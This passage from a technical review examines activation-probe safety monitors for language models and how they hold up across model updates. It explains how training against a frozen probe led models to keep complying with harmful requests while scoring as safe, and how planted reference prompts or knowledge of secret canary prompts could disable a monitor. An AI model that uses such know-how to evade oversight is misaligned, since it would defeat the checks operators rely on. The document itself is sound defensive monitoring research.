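The updates discussed so far did not use the probe's scores in training, but developers can also train a model against a probe by rewarding activations that the probe scores as safe. A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). Their harmfulness experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote replies, the probe scored their activations, and a LoRA update trained the model to produce safer scores. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers on ordinary instructions.

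The team compared three ways of handling the probe during training. The last two columns give the best-layer AUROC of a new linear probe, fitted after the model had been trained against a single linear probe.

| Regime | Probe after each model update | Effect on harmful replies | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Unchanged | Harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
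| Continuously updated | Training continues from its current weights | Large reduction | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | Fitted again from scratch | Similar to continuous updating | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Harmful and benign activations had moved in the same direction until even the harmful ones were on the safe side of the probe's boundary. This is the common shift described earlier, but here training caused it by optimising against the probe. The two classes were still separable, so a new probe worked about as well as the original had.

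In the other two regimes, the probe direction turned by up to about 90°. It's hard to say how much of that reflects a change in the model, because Wehner and Fritz's probes with an average cosine of 0.25 were about 76° apart even though they came from the same model. The Zurich and Tübingen team refitted on the same stored replies each time, so sampling should account for less of the angle they measured.

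Harmfulness remained readable at the best layer in every regime. However, some later layers became harder to read when the team retrained the probe from scratch at each step, so an operator would have to choose the layer again. When the team instead trained against a set of 16 non-linear probes, new linear probes scored slightly lower, at 0.84 to 0.87. Dishonesty in Qwen3-14B also stayed readable, at 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

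One example leaves some doubt about what the refitted probe detects. The trained Llama model gave a harmless recipe containing the word "bomb", and the refitted probe scored the reply as benign overall but gave its highest scores to that word. The team takes this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally mean that the probe partly responds to vocabulary.

Wehner and Fritz found less evasion in their toxicity study. After DPO on replies chosen using a single probe, that probe still had an AUROC of 0.977. When they instead added the probe's score to the training loss as a penalty, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. New probes reached 0.973.

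The results probably differ because DPO uses the probe only to rank finished replies. With a penalty, gradients pass through the probe, so the optimiser can directly adjust the activations to lower the score. The frozen regime in the Zurich and Tübingen experiment also passed gradients through the probe, and the pressure was stronger because the probe was the only signal for reducing harmful replies.

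A low score from a probe used in training is weak evidence of good behaviour, because training would have lowered the score whether or not the behaviour improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. Updating the probe during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the updated probe is also a target. The operator needs separate evidence from probes that weren't used in training and from grading the finished model's replies.

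### What a model represents and what it does

A monitor can be accurate on a model that no longer refuses most harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. A frozen probe on the last token of the request had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 on every model, and its accuracy at the old threshold was at least 97.7%. Yet one of the models, a fine-tune of Ministral-8B, complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

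An operator can therefore still use the probe to block harmful requests when the model fails to refuse them. But the operator can't take a working probe as evidence that the model itself still behaves safely.

The separation between harmful and harmless requests fell by at most a tenth when averaged over the request's tokens, but by more than half at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. This supports the earlier conjecture that last-token probes are more fragile. It also suggests that a probe on the request's own tokens is more likely to survive an update but may be less sensitive to a change in how the model will respond.

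The anonymous submission *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* found that a probe's AUROC could also hold up after compression without guaranteeing that the model still refused, as Shire and Kim report. Subtracting the compressed model's own average activation restored most of the detections the probe had lost.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied the same gap on questions unrelated to safety, in six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′), the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, by 0.34 on average. For a model that started at chance, such a fall would lower the AUROC of its answers from 0.5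 to about 0.4.

On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected their answers.

Laubrock also tested how easily training can change the answers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Probes on the texts themselves changed little, so a monitor reading those positions would have given almost no sign that the model's judgments had changed.

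Behaviour can also decline gradually. In the reinforcement-learning run that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while a refitted probe's ability to recover the right answer showed no clear trend. With about 300 questions per checkpoint, the fall is only around two standard errors, and the absence of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant. By contrast, an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, made fewer errors during supervised fine-tuning, falling from 194 to 58 in 400 questions, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953.

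Such gaps between probe and model accuracy can arise even when no information about the answer is lost on the way to the output, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a toy example. Suppose the correct answer is either 0 or 1, and the model always gives option 0 a score of 0. It gives option 1 a score of −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when the answer is 1. The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever the answer is 1. A probe could be right every time, but the correct answer can also be read exactly from the output score for option 1.

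One comparison used questions that a fully trained Pythia-1.4B model got wrong. Classifiers trained on the model's final activations did no better on these questions than classifiers trained on its output scores. A gap between a probe and a model's answers therefore doesn't show where the model goes wrong, or that repairing one internal step would fix the error.

Only behavioural tests can show whether an updated model still refuses. If the monitor tracks the model's conduct, the graded answers from these tests can also serve as labels for refitting the probe. The operator should keep some of these answers out of the training set to test the new probe.

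## Can a monitor be built to survive updates?

An operator can design a monitor so that updates are likely to disturb it less, but most of the evidence concerns AUROC. The table compares four approaches, of which only the choice of checkpoint has evidence at a frozen threshold.

| Design | Tested on updates of one model? | AUROC after the change | False-positive rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
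| Anchored probe | Yes, on two small models | Smaller losses if the probe combines several layers | Not reported |
| Mean-difference probe | Mostly on moves between different models | Better than logistic regression on most tasks | Not reported |
| Probe fitted on a post-trained checkpoint | Yes | Little change, as with probes fitted on base models | Usually drifts less than from a base model |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Yes, but without a monitor | Not reported | Not reported |

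### Describing an input by its distances to anchors

A standard probe depends on the coordinates of one model's activation space. Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace those coordinates with distances to a fixed list of example prompts, called anchors. For anchors a₁ to aₖ, the probe's input is

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))], where θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

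θ is the angle between two activations. Logistic regression then learns one weight per anchor. With 300 anchors, the probe always receives 300 numbers, so it can run on a successor with shorter vectors, which a standard probe can't.

The single-layer version takes h from one layer. The whole-network version joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, which has 131,072 components for Llama-3.1-8B, so the operator doesn't have to decide which layer of a new model corresponds to the one used in the old model.

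A two-dimensional example shows which changes to the activations leave the angles the same. Suppose a prompt has activation (3, 4) and the two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are 53° and 37°.

| Change to the model | Prompt | Anchors | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 53°, 37° |
| Everything rotates by 90° | (−4, 3) | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 53°, 37° |
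| Everything shifts by (2, 0) | (5, 4) | (3, 0), (2, 1) | 39°, 12° |

Rotating all the activations preserves the angles between the prompt and the anchors, but adding the same vector to every activation changes them, because the angles are measured from a fixed origin. Subtracting the average anchor activation from every activation would cancel this shift, but Bakker and Louizos use the activations as they are.

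Protection against rotation also requires running the anchors through the new model. If the operator keeps the old anchor vectors, the rotation in the example changes the angles to 143° and 53°.

In a related design by Leask and Al Moubayed, the probe direction is a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. They report that affine transformations of the activation space, which include shifting every activation by the same amount as well as rotations, do not affect such probes.

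### Do anchored probes survive fine-tuning?

Bakker and Louizos tested anchored probes on updates to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes distinguished safe from unsafe XSTest prompts using the last token's activation. Each of three random splits used 315 prompts as both training data and anchors, and the other 135 for testing.

The updates were small LoRA and QLoRA fine-tunes on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Half of the examples had safe replies, and the other half had unsafe replies that Bakker and Louizos replaced with short refusals. The table gives the average change in AUROC over nine runs. The standard and single-layer figures are averages over the six layers that Duan used. The multi-layer probe combines those six layers instead of the whole network.

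| Model and update | Standard | Single-layer anchored | Multi-layer anchored, old anchor vectors | Multi-layer anchored, anchors rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.074 | −0.042 | −0.034 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.071 | −0.033 | −0.058 |
| 3B, LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.068 | −0.033 | −0.032 |
| 3B, LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.036 | −0.065 |
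| 7B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.048 | −0.067 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.058 | −0.075 | −0.012 | −0.015 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −0.081 | −0.130 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 examples | −0.051 | −0.065 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

With the old anchor vectors, the multi-layer probe's average loss stayed below 0.05 in every setting. The single-layer anchored probe did worse than the standard probe in all four settings on the 7B model.

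The multi-layer probe did best with the old anchor vectors, so invariance to rotation can't explain its success. Rerunning the anchors on the updated model, which does protect against rotation, pushed the average loss above 0.05 in two settings. However, rerunning them roughly halved the single-layer probe's losses on the 7B model, so prompts and anchors probably moved partly in the same way. Replacing each angle with its cosine, which has the same invariances, raised the multi-layer probe's losses on the 3B model to between 0.063 and 0.077.

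Much of the benefit may instead come from combining layers. The fairest comparison would be with a standard probe that also reads all six layers together, but the update tests don't include one.

AUROC also makes the multi-layer probe look more robust than it is. In the 3B model's LoRA run with 256 examples, its AUROC fell from 0.993 to about 0.960, while the single-layer anchored probe's fell from 0.938 to about 0.870. By the earlier formula for round clouds, both lost almost 30% of their separation. In the corresponding run on the 7B model, the multi-layer probe did much better, losing about 6% of its separation, compared with 48% for the single-layer probe.

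Bakker and Louizos report no false-positive rates at a frozen threshold for these updates. An operator using an anchored probe should therefore still recount flags on the calibration prompts and expect to reset the threshold.

### Moving an anchored probe to another model

Bakker and Louizos also moved frozen anchored probes between independently trained models, which is a harder test than an ordinary update. They used the whole-network version and reran the anchors on each new model. To choose which source model's probe to use, they tested each candidate on the other source models, without labels from the target model.

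| What the probe predicts | AUROC, probe trained on the target model | AUROC, probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two options) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Standard probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers. An anchored probe developed on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Moving an anchored probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave results near chance.

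Some failures would be hard to notice without labels. Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B both contained a signal that the transferred probes did not detect. On TruthfulQA, every probe from another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred maths probe reached only 0.524, while one trained on the model reached 0.787.

The losses are also larger at low false-positive rates. At a 10% false-positive rate, anchored probes detected 49.1% of correct maths solutions when trained on the target models and 38.7% when transferred. The threshold for the 10% rate was set using each target model's own scores, so these figures don't show how a frozen threshold would perform.

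An anchored probe takes more compute to run than a linear one. It needs one unlabelled pass over the anchors for each new model and activations from every layer for each monitored input. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured 148 MB of stored anchors and about 7 milliseconds per input on four processor threads for the whole-network version. A linear probe on one layer took about 0.001 milliseconds. Seven milliseconds may be acceptable for one check per request, but the delay would accumulate if the monitor ran on every token.

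### Simpler probes transfer better

A mean-difference probe uses the difference between the average harmful and benign activations, Δμ, as its direction. It has no regularisation setting to tune. Alpman and Altun compared it with more flexible probes by varying one number, γ:

w = Σ_γ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_γ = (1 − γ)Σ + γσ̄²I

Σ is the covariance within each class, σ̄² is the average variance per component, and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant, which gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little. At γ = 1 it is the mean-difference probe.

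They moved each probe between four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, covering all 12 pairs of source and target model. To match the coordinates of each pair, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and fitted a Procrustes rotation, the same kind of map used for realignment after an update. The table gives the median AUROC on the target model.

| Task | γ = 0.001 | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Mean difference, trained on the target |
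|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, hh-rlhf | 0.940 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| Unsafe prompts, XSTest | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| True statements, TruthfulQA | 0.602 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| Hard problems, MATH-500 | 0.608 | 0.705 | 0.776 | 0.787 |

The mean-difference probe tied with logistic regression on the first task and beat it on the others. Part of the reason is that low-variance directions are unstable even within one model. When Alpman and Altun trained two probes on separate halves of the same data, the cosine similarity between their directions was at most 0.18 at γ = 0.3, but at least 0.78 at γ = 1. High-variance directions also matched better across models. Cross-validation on the original model doesn't reveal this weakness, because a direction can improve the score on that model without transferring to others.

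A simpler probe can perform worse before the model changes and transfer only slightly better. On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC on the probe's own model from 0.931 to 0.873 and raised the AUROC after transfer from 0.813 to 0.824. Logistic regression also transferred better when probes for prompt injection moved to both a new dataset and a new model, at 0.835 compared with 0.781.

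These results are only indirect evidence about updates, but they fit the earlier update tests. In those tests, Tsatsos's mean-difference probes lost little, and a weaker penalty made Shire and Kim's logistic probes less stable. Using a mean-difference probe doesn't protect the threshold, however, because an update that shifts all activations along Δμ still moves every score.

Alpman and Altun set new thresholds on each target model to give a 5% false-positive rate on half of XSTest's safe prompts. At these thresholds, the transferred mean-difference probe detected 81.1% of unsafe prompts, compared with 50.7% for logistic regression. Their version of the whole-network anchored probe detected 6.2% with logistic regression and 40.6% with a mean-difference probe.

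The false-positive rate depended heavily on which benign prompts were used to set the threshold. With the threshold set on benign prompts from a different dataset, the transferred mean-difference probe flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts. A mean-difference probe trained on the target model flagged 27%, so most of this error did not come from the change of model.

#### Why didn't a closer fit improve transfer?

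Alpman and Altun found that how closely a map reproduces one model's activations from another's is a poor guide to how well probes work with that map. On all 30 ordered pairs of six models, ridge regression and other flexible maps matched the anchor activations more closely than a Procrustes rotation did, with cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60. But mean-difference probes had a four-task AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 with the flexible maps, compared with 0.88 with the rotation. The rotation kept its advantage with 20,000 anchor sentences instead of 600.

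The likely reason is that a map can reproduce most of the variation in ordinary text while distorting the directions a probe needs. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and ridge regression scales each direction by variance / (variance + 5). It keeps 95% of the first direction but only 17% of the second. The error is less than 1% of the total variance, so the fit looks excellent, but a probe that uses both directions gives the second less than a fifth of its proper weight relative to the first.

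In the real models, the highest-variance quarter of directions contained 97.3% of the variance in the anchor sentences. About 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared length lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter about seven times as strongly as the highest, whereas a rotation preserves lengths and angles within the space that the anchors cover.

An operator choosing a realignment map after an update should therefore compare maps by the probe's AUROC on stored labelled prompts. But an operator who has those prompts can usually do better by refitting the probe. Alpman and Altun found that a transferred probe performed about as well as one refitted on four labels from the new model on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. They recommend transfer mainly when the original training text is unavailable.

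### Which checkpoint should the probe come from?

An operator serving several descendants of one base model could fit a single probe on the base model and use it on all of them. This is reasonable if only the ranking of prompts matters, since Tsatsos's base-model probes kept their AUROC on chat and distilled successors. The feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe may help explain why their AUROC held, since the base model's features remain usable after chat training.

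The case for using a post-trained checkpoint is stronger when the threshold matters. The false-positive rate drifted less after updates to post-trained models, both in Shire and Kim's OLMo-2 comparisons and in *The base case*, the anonymous submission they summarise. But a monitor built on a post-trained model can still fail, since the Mistral update after which the monitor failed open was from one chat model to another.

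Probes fitted on post-trained models may also be more accurate from the start. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compares new probes trained with the same prompts on base models and their aligned counterparts. In every comparison, the aligned model's probe had a higher AUROC, by 0.026 to 0.043.

A base-model probe might still last longer under later updates. When used on a fine-tuned chat model, it has to work across two rounds of training, one more than a probe fitted on the chat model. A fair test would set both probes' thresholds on the chat model and then apply the same fine-tune. As a compromise, an operator with few labels could keep the base-model probe but set its threshold on the checkpoint being served.

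Similarity in family or size is a weak guide to which source model's probes will transfer best to an unrelated model. In Bakker and Louizos's tests on unsafe replies, single anchored probes averaged an AUROC of 0.849 within the same model family and 0.808 across families. The choice of source model made a larger difference. Probes from Mistral-7B averaged 0.664 on other models, while those from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876.

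Alpman and Altun rotated mean-difference probes from several model families into the target model's space and averaged them. This raised AUROC by 0.004 to 0.018 over the typical single source. An operator could also average probes from several checkpoints of one model, but Alpman and Altun didn't test that.

### Constraining the fine-tune instead

A developer who controls the update can try to keep a chosen direction in place during training. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tried this with the refusal direction, which they computed at each layer as the difference between average activations on malicious and benign instructions. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

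L = L_task + α Σ |r·h_t − r·h₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, h₀ is a token's activation before fine-tuning, and h_t is its activation at training step t. The sum covers all layers and the tokens of the training replies, and α sets the strength of the constraint. The constraint adds to the loss when an activation moves along r, but not when it moves at right angles to r.

They fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general instructions. The direction drifted most in the first epoch (one pass through the data), so they also tried a warm-up that applied a strong constraint for the first few epochs and then switched to ordinary training. In the table, attack success is the average share of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, for which a keyword check found no refusal. Accuracy is the share of 500 reasoning questions answered correctly.

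| Training | Llama 2 7B: attack success / accuracy | Llama 3 8B: attack success / accuracy | Qwen2 7B: attack success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| No constraint | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Warm-up | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
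| Warm-up and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The light constraint hardly affected accuracy but did little for Llama 3's safety. A strong constraint throughout training improved safety further but reduced the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. The warm-up mostly avoided that loss, but the Llama models needed about four extra epochs on top of the usual ten, and Qwen2 needed about 16 extra. Adding safety examples roughly halved the number of extra epochs.

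Du and colleagues measured refusals and the angle of the refusal direction, which moved less with the constraint. They didn't test a monitor, so their results don't show whether its AUROC or false-positive rate would stay stable. Their penalty also covers tokens in the training replies, while most of the monitors discussed so far use activations from the prompt.

A developer could adapt the penalty to protect a particular monitor. A linear probe's score changes by v·Δ(x), so the developer could add the square of this change, averaged over stored benign and harmful prompts, to the training loss. If the penalty stayed close to zero on similar new prompts, both rates at the old threshold would stay nearly the same. The developer would have to check this on prompts left out of training.

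However, protecting a monitor this way makes it a training target, which brings the problems described in the previous section. The penalty trains the model to keep the monitor's scores the same, even if the model's behaviour or its understanding of the prompts has changed.

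## What does continuous monitoring of a changing model require?

To keep an activation monitor valid, an operator has to test it on each new version of the model before that version reaches users. The operator needs access to the model's activations, a record of which model version each monitor belongs to, protected sets of benign and harmful test prompts, and another safeguard until the monitor has passed. Experiments on small open-weight models support most of the testing steps, but the case for record-keeping and a fallback rests mainly on engineering judgement.

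### How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use activation monitors

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a prompt can run to a million tokens, with the harmful request taking up only a few of them. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe they selected examines every run of ten consecutive tokens instead. A small neural network gives each token j a value vⱼ and a weight αⱼ, and the score is the highest weighted average in any window:

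s = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), where j runs from t − 9 to t

The full version of the probe uses ten sets of weights and values. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of the attacks in long ones. Training a probe on long prompts took 22 times as much compute, so this design should reduce the compute needed to refit the probe for a new model.

The probe is the first stage of a cascade with two thresholds. The system clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

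Kramár and colleagues set the probe's own threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than by aiming for a false-positive target. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 to missed attacks. To repeat this procedure after an update, the operator would have to run both benign prompts and the labelled attacks through the new model.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar arrangement in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They scored each token with a linear probe, kept a running average that gave half its weight to the newest token, and used the highest value of that average as the prompt's score. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. As the first stage of a cascade, it cut the computation needed for classification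 more than tenfold with little loss of performance, but nobody had tested it against attackers trying to evade it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later system designed for production. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. In a shadow deployment, where the system scored live traffic without acting on it, it flagged 0.05%. In over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

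OpenAI added activation classifiers in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers cover sensitive subjects in two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The security vendor NeuralTrust says an alarm pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it.

### What have the companies disclosed about revalidation?

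In their paper's main text, Kramár and colleagues don't describe how Google retests its probes when Gemini changes. The overview of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for a finished system and doesn't compare the same monitor before and after a model release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) comes closer. Before releasing Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI repeated its tests of known jailbreaks to check that its safeguards still covered them. It also planned to keep adjusting the safeguards after release to reduce unnecessary interruptions. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention whether OpenAI refitted the activation classifiers or reset their thresholds for the new model. The omission isn't evidence that any of the companies skips such tests, which may well be routine internally.

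A test of the whole safety system can also hide a stale monitor. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks without help from other safeguards, so the monitor matters for only the other 8.5%. Suppose a monitor's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, as it did in the Mistral update after which the monitor failed open, and its misses were independent of the model's. The share of jailbreaks that got past both would rise only from 2.2% to 5.4%. An operator should therefore test the monitor separately as well as the whole system.

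### The requirements and the evidence for them

| Requirement | Why the operator needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the updated model's activations | Without them, the operator can't score any test prompts | Follows from how the monitor works |
| A record tying each monitor to an exact model version and setup | Prompt format and configuration can change along with the weights | Experiments show that format and token position can matter; what to record is judgement |
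| A benign reference set that attackers can't alter | A few planted prompts can disable a monitor when its threshold is re-set | Experiment |
| A secret set of harmful prompts | Benign scores don't show whether detection has fallen | Experiment, though without an attacker who adapts to the set |
| A test before every release | Updates can move the false-positive rate with little change in AUROC | Experiment |
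| A rule for re-setting or refitting | Different kinds of damage need different repairs | Experiments on the repairs; the cut-offs are judgement |
| A fallback | Testing and repair take time | Judgement |

A monitoring record needs more than a model's public name to identify the model. In August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models. OpenAI's system card for that month's update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the new version in ChatGPT from the July version still running in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI applied the "same set of safeguards" to the August models, but that phrase doesn't specify whether a probe kept its old weights and threshold.

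A usable record of the model and its monitor would identify the model's weights, any adapter and the tokeniser each by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. It would also list the quantisation method, chat template, default system prompt, position-encoding settings and serving software. For the monitor, it would include the layer, token rule, standardisation statistics, probe weights, threshold, target rate and latest test results.

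The record also has to cover every route by which requests reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Recalibrating a monitor could not have fixed this gap in coverage. Working filters that flagged even 0.05% of the 133 million chats would have raised about 66,500 alarms, so an operator could catch a gap like this by looking for routes that never produce an alarm.

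Benign and harmful reference prompts need different protection. The main danger to the benign set is tampering. In Shire and Kim's tests, planting ten prompts among 1,000 nearly disabled the re-set monitor, because with a 1% false-positive target, ten are enough to push the threshold above every genuinely benign score. Planting five lowered its detection rate by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases. Hashing each approved prompt would reveal later changes to the set, but it wouldn't catch a bad prompt that had already been approved.

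Harmful canary prompts must also stay secret, because an attacker who knows them could train an update that preserves the monitor's scores only on those prompts. It seems sensible to keep them from whoever trains the update.

Operators who fine-tune on user conversations have to keep both sets out of the training data. A filter should compare every turn of each conversation with both sets, because checking only the opening prompts left evaluation prompts in Shire and Kim's HH-harmless data.

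In the release test, the operator scores both reference sets on the old and new models, using the numerical precision, template and serving software that users will get. If the template has changed, also scoring the new model with the old template would help separate the template's effect from that of the weights.

It's worth testing the pipeline first with an update that changes nothing. Shire and Kim did this with untrained LoRA adapters, and the activations matched the base model's bit for bit at all 17 layers they examined. If the monitor's scores change in such a test, the cause is something other than the model's weights.

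Past conversations can supply more realistic test prompts. To forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour before release, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then graded the new replies for unsafe content. When OpenAI used the same method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2. An operator could also record activations during such a simulation and count the monitor's alarms, though without labels it wouldn't know which were correct.

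**The decision rule.** Writing the rule before the test makes it harder to excuse a bad result when a release is already late. One possible version, for a monitor with a target false-positive rate, would be:

| Result on the updated model | Action |
|---|---|
| False positives and detection both within limits | Keep the monitor and record the result |
| False positives outside limits, separation intact | Re-set the threshold, then check detection again |
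| Separation or detection in any category below its limit | Try realignment with a new threshold, or refit |
| Refitted probe still below its limit | Use another safeguard or hold the release |
| Model complies with more harmful requests | Investigate the model, even if the monitor passes |

The experiments described earlier support this order of repairs but don't show what the limits should be. Shire and Kim's two-fold limits are a convenient starting point, but an operator whose reviewers are already at full capacity may be unable to handle even a 50% increase in false alarms.

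The simplest fallback is to keep serving the old model with its validated monitor. If the new model has to go out immediately, a text classifier can check its traffic, but this takes more compute. In the setting that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic increased compute by about 25%.

For a prompt monitor, the operator could also keep the old model running just to read prompts. The old probe would score the old model's activations while the new model wrote the reply. This preserves the monitor's error rates on the same traffic, but the operator has to keep two models in memory and process every prompt twice. The old probe's scores also can't show how the new model represents the prompt.

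### What does a threshold failure do to the workload?

A service with a million benign requests a day gets 10,000 false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate. At 15.12%, the rate after the first Mistral update, it gets about 151,000. If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm and works eight hours a day, the operator needs 21 reviewers before the update and 315 after it.

The operator is unlikely to find another 294 reviewers overnight. Suppose the service also receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and had just enough reviewers to read every alarm before the update. The table uses the detection rates from the same Mistral update.

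| Situation | Harmful requests flagged | Alarms reviewed | Harmful requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 396 | 10,396 of 10,396 | 396 |
| After, alarms read in random order | 791 | 10,396 of 151,991 | About 54 |
| After, highest scores read first | 791 | 10,396 of 151,991 | About 350 |

The monitor flags twice as many harmful requests as before, but reviewers working in random order see far fewer of them. Reviewing the highest-scoring requests first recovers most of the loss because it works almost like resetting the threshold at 1%. This is a useful emergency measure, but it doesn't help if the system blocks flagged requests before anyone reviews them.

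A second-stage classifier can absorb more alarms than people can, but its workload grows just as fast. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of a cascade on harmless traffic as

total cost = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs per request of the two stages and f is the share of requests that the first stage passes on. In the version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* without probes, the first stage is a language model that costs about a third as much as the second. For a probe, the table below uses the illustrative figures from the earlier paper, in which a probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model and a large classifier costs 25%. The second stage's cost per request is 1.

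| First stage | Cost with 1% passed on | Cost with 15.12% passed on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.34 | 0.48 | 1.4 times |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.155 | 11 times |

The cascade with a probe still uses much less compute after the failure. But the probe itself uses almost none, so the cascade's compute use depends almost entirely on the share of requests passed to the second stage. When that share rises, an operator with only enough second-stage capacity for normal traffic will run out. The system then has to delay replies or let some through unchecked, and the operator should decide in advance which it will do.

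The second stage also limits how many users see a wrongful refusal. If it upholds 5% of the false alarms it receives, refusals of benign requests rise from 500 to about 7,600 a day. The figure might be lower, since many of the newly flagged prompts would presumably be ordinary and easy for a language model to clear.

#### When scores fall in a cascade

A downward shift is harder to notice because it reduces the second stage's workload. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1, averaging 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A two-threshold cascade might set its lower threshold so that 8% of benign prompts score above it, and its upper threshold so that 0.1% do.

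| Shift in all scores | Benign prompts sent to the language model | Benign prompts treated as attacks at once | Harmful prompts cleared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Up by 0.5 | 17.8% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
| Down by 0.5 | 2.8% | 0.02% | 13.7% |

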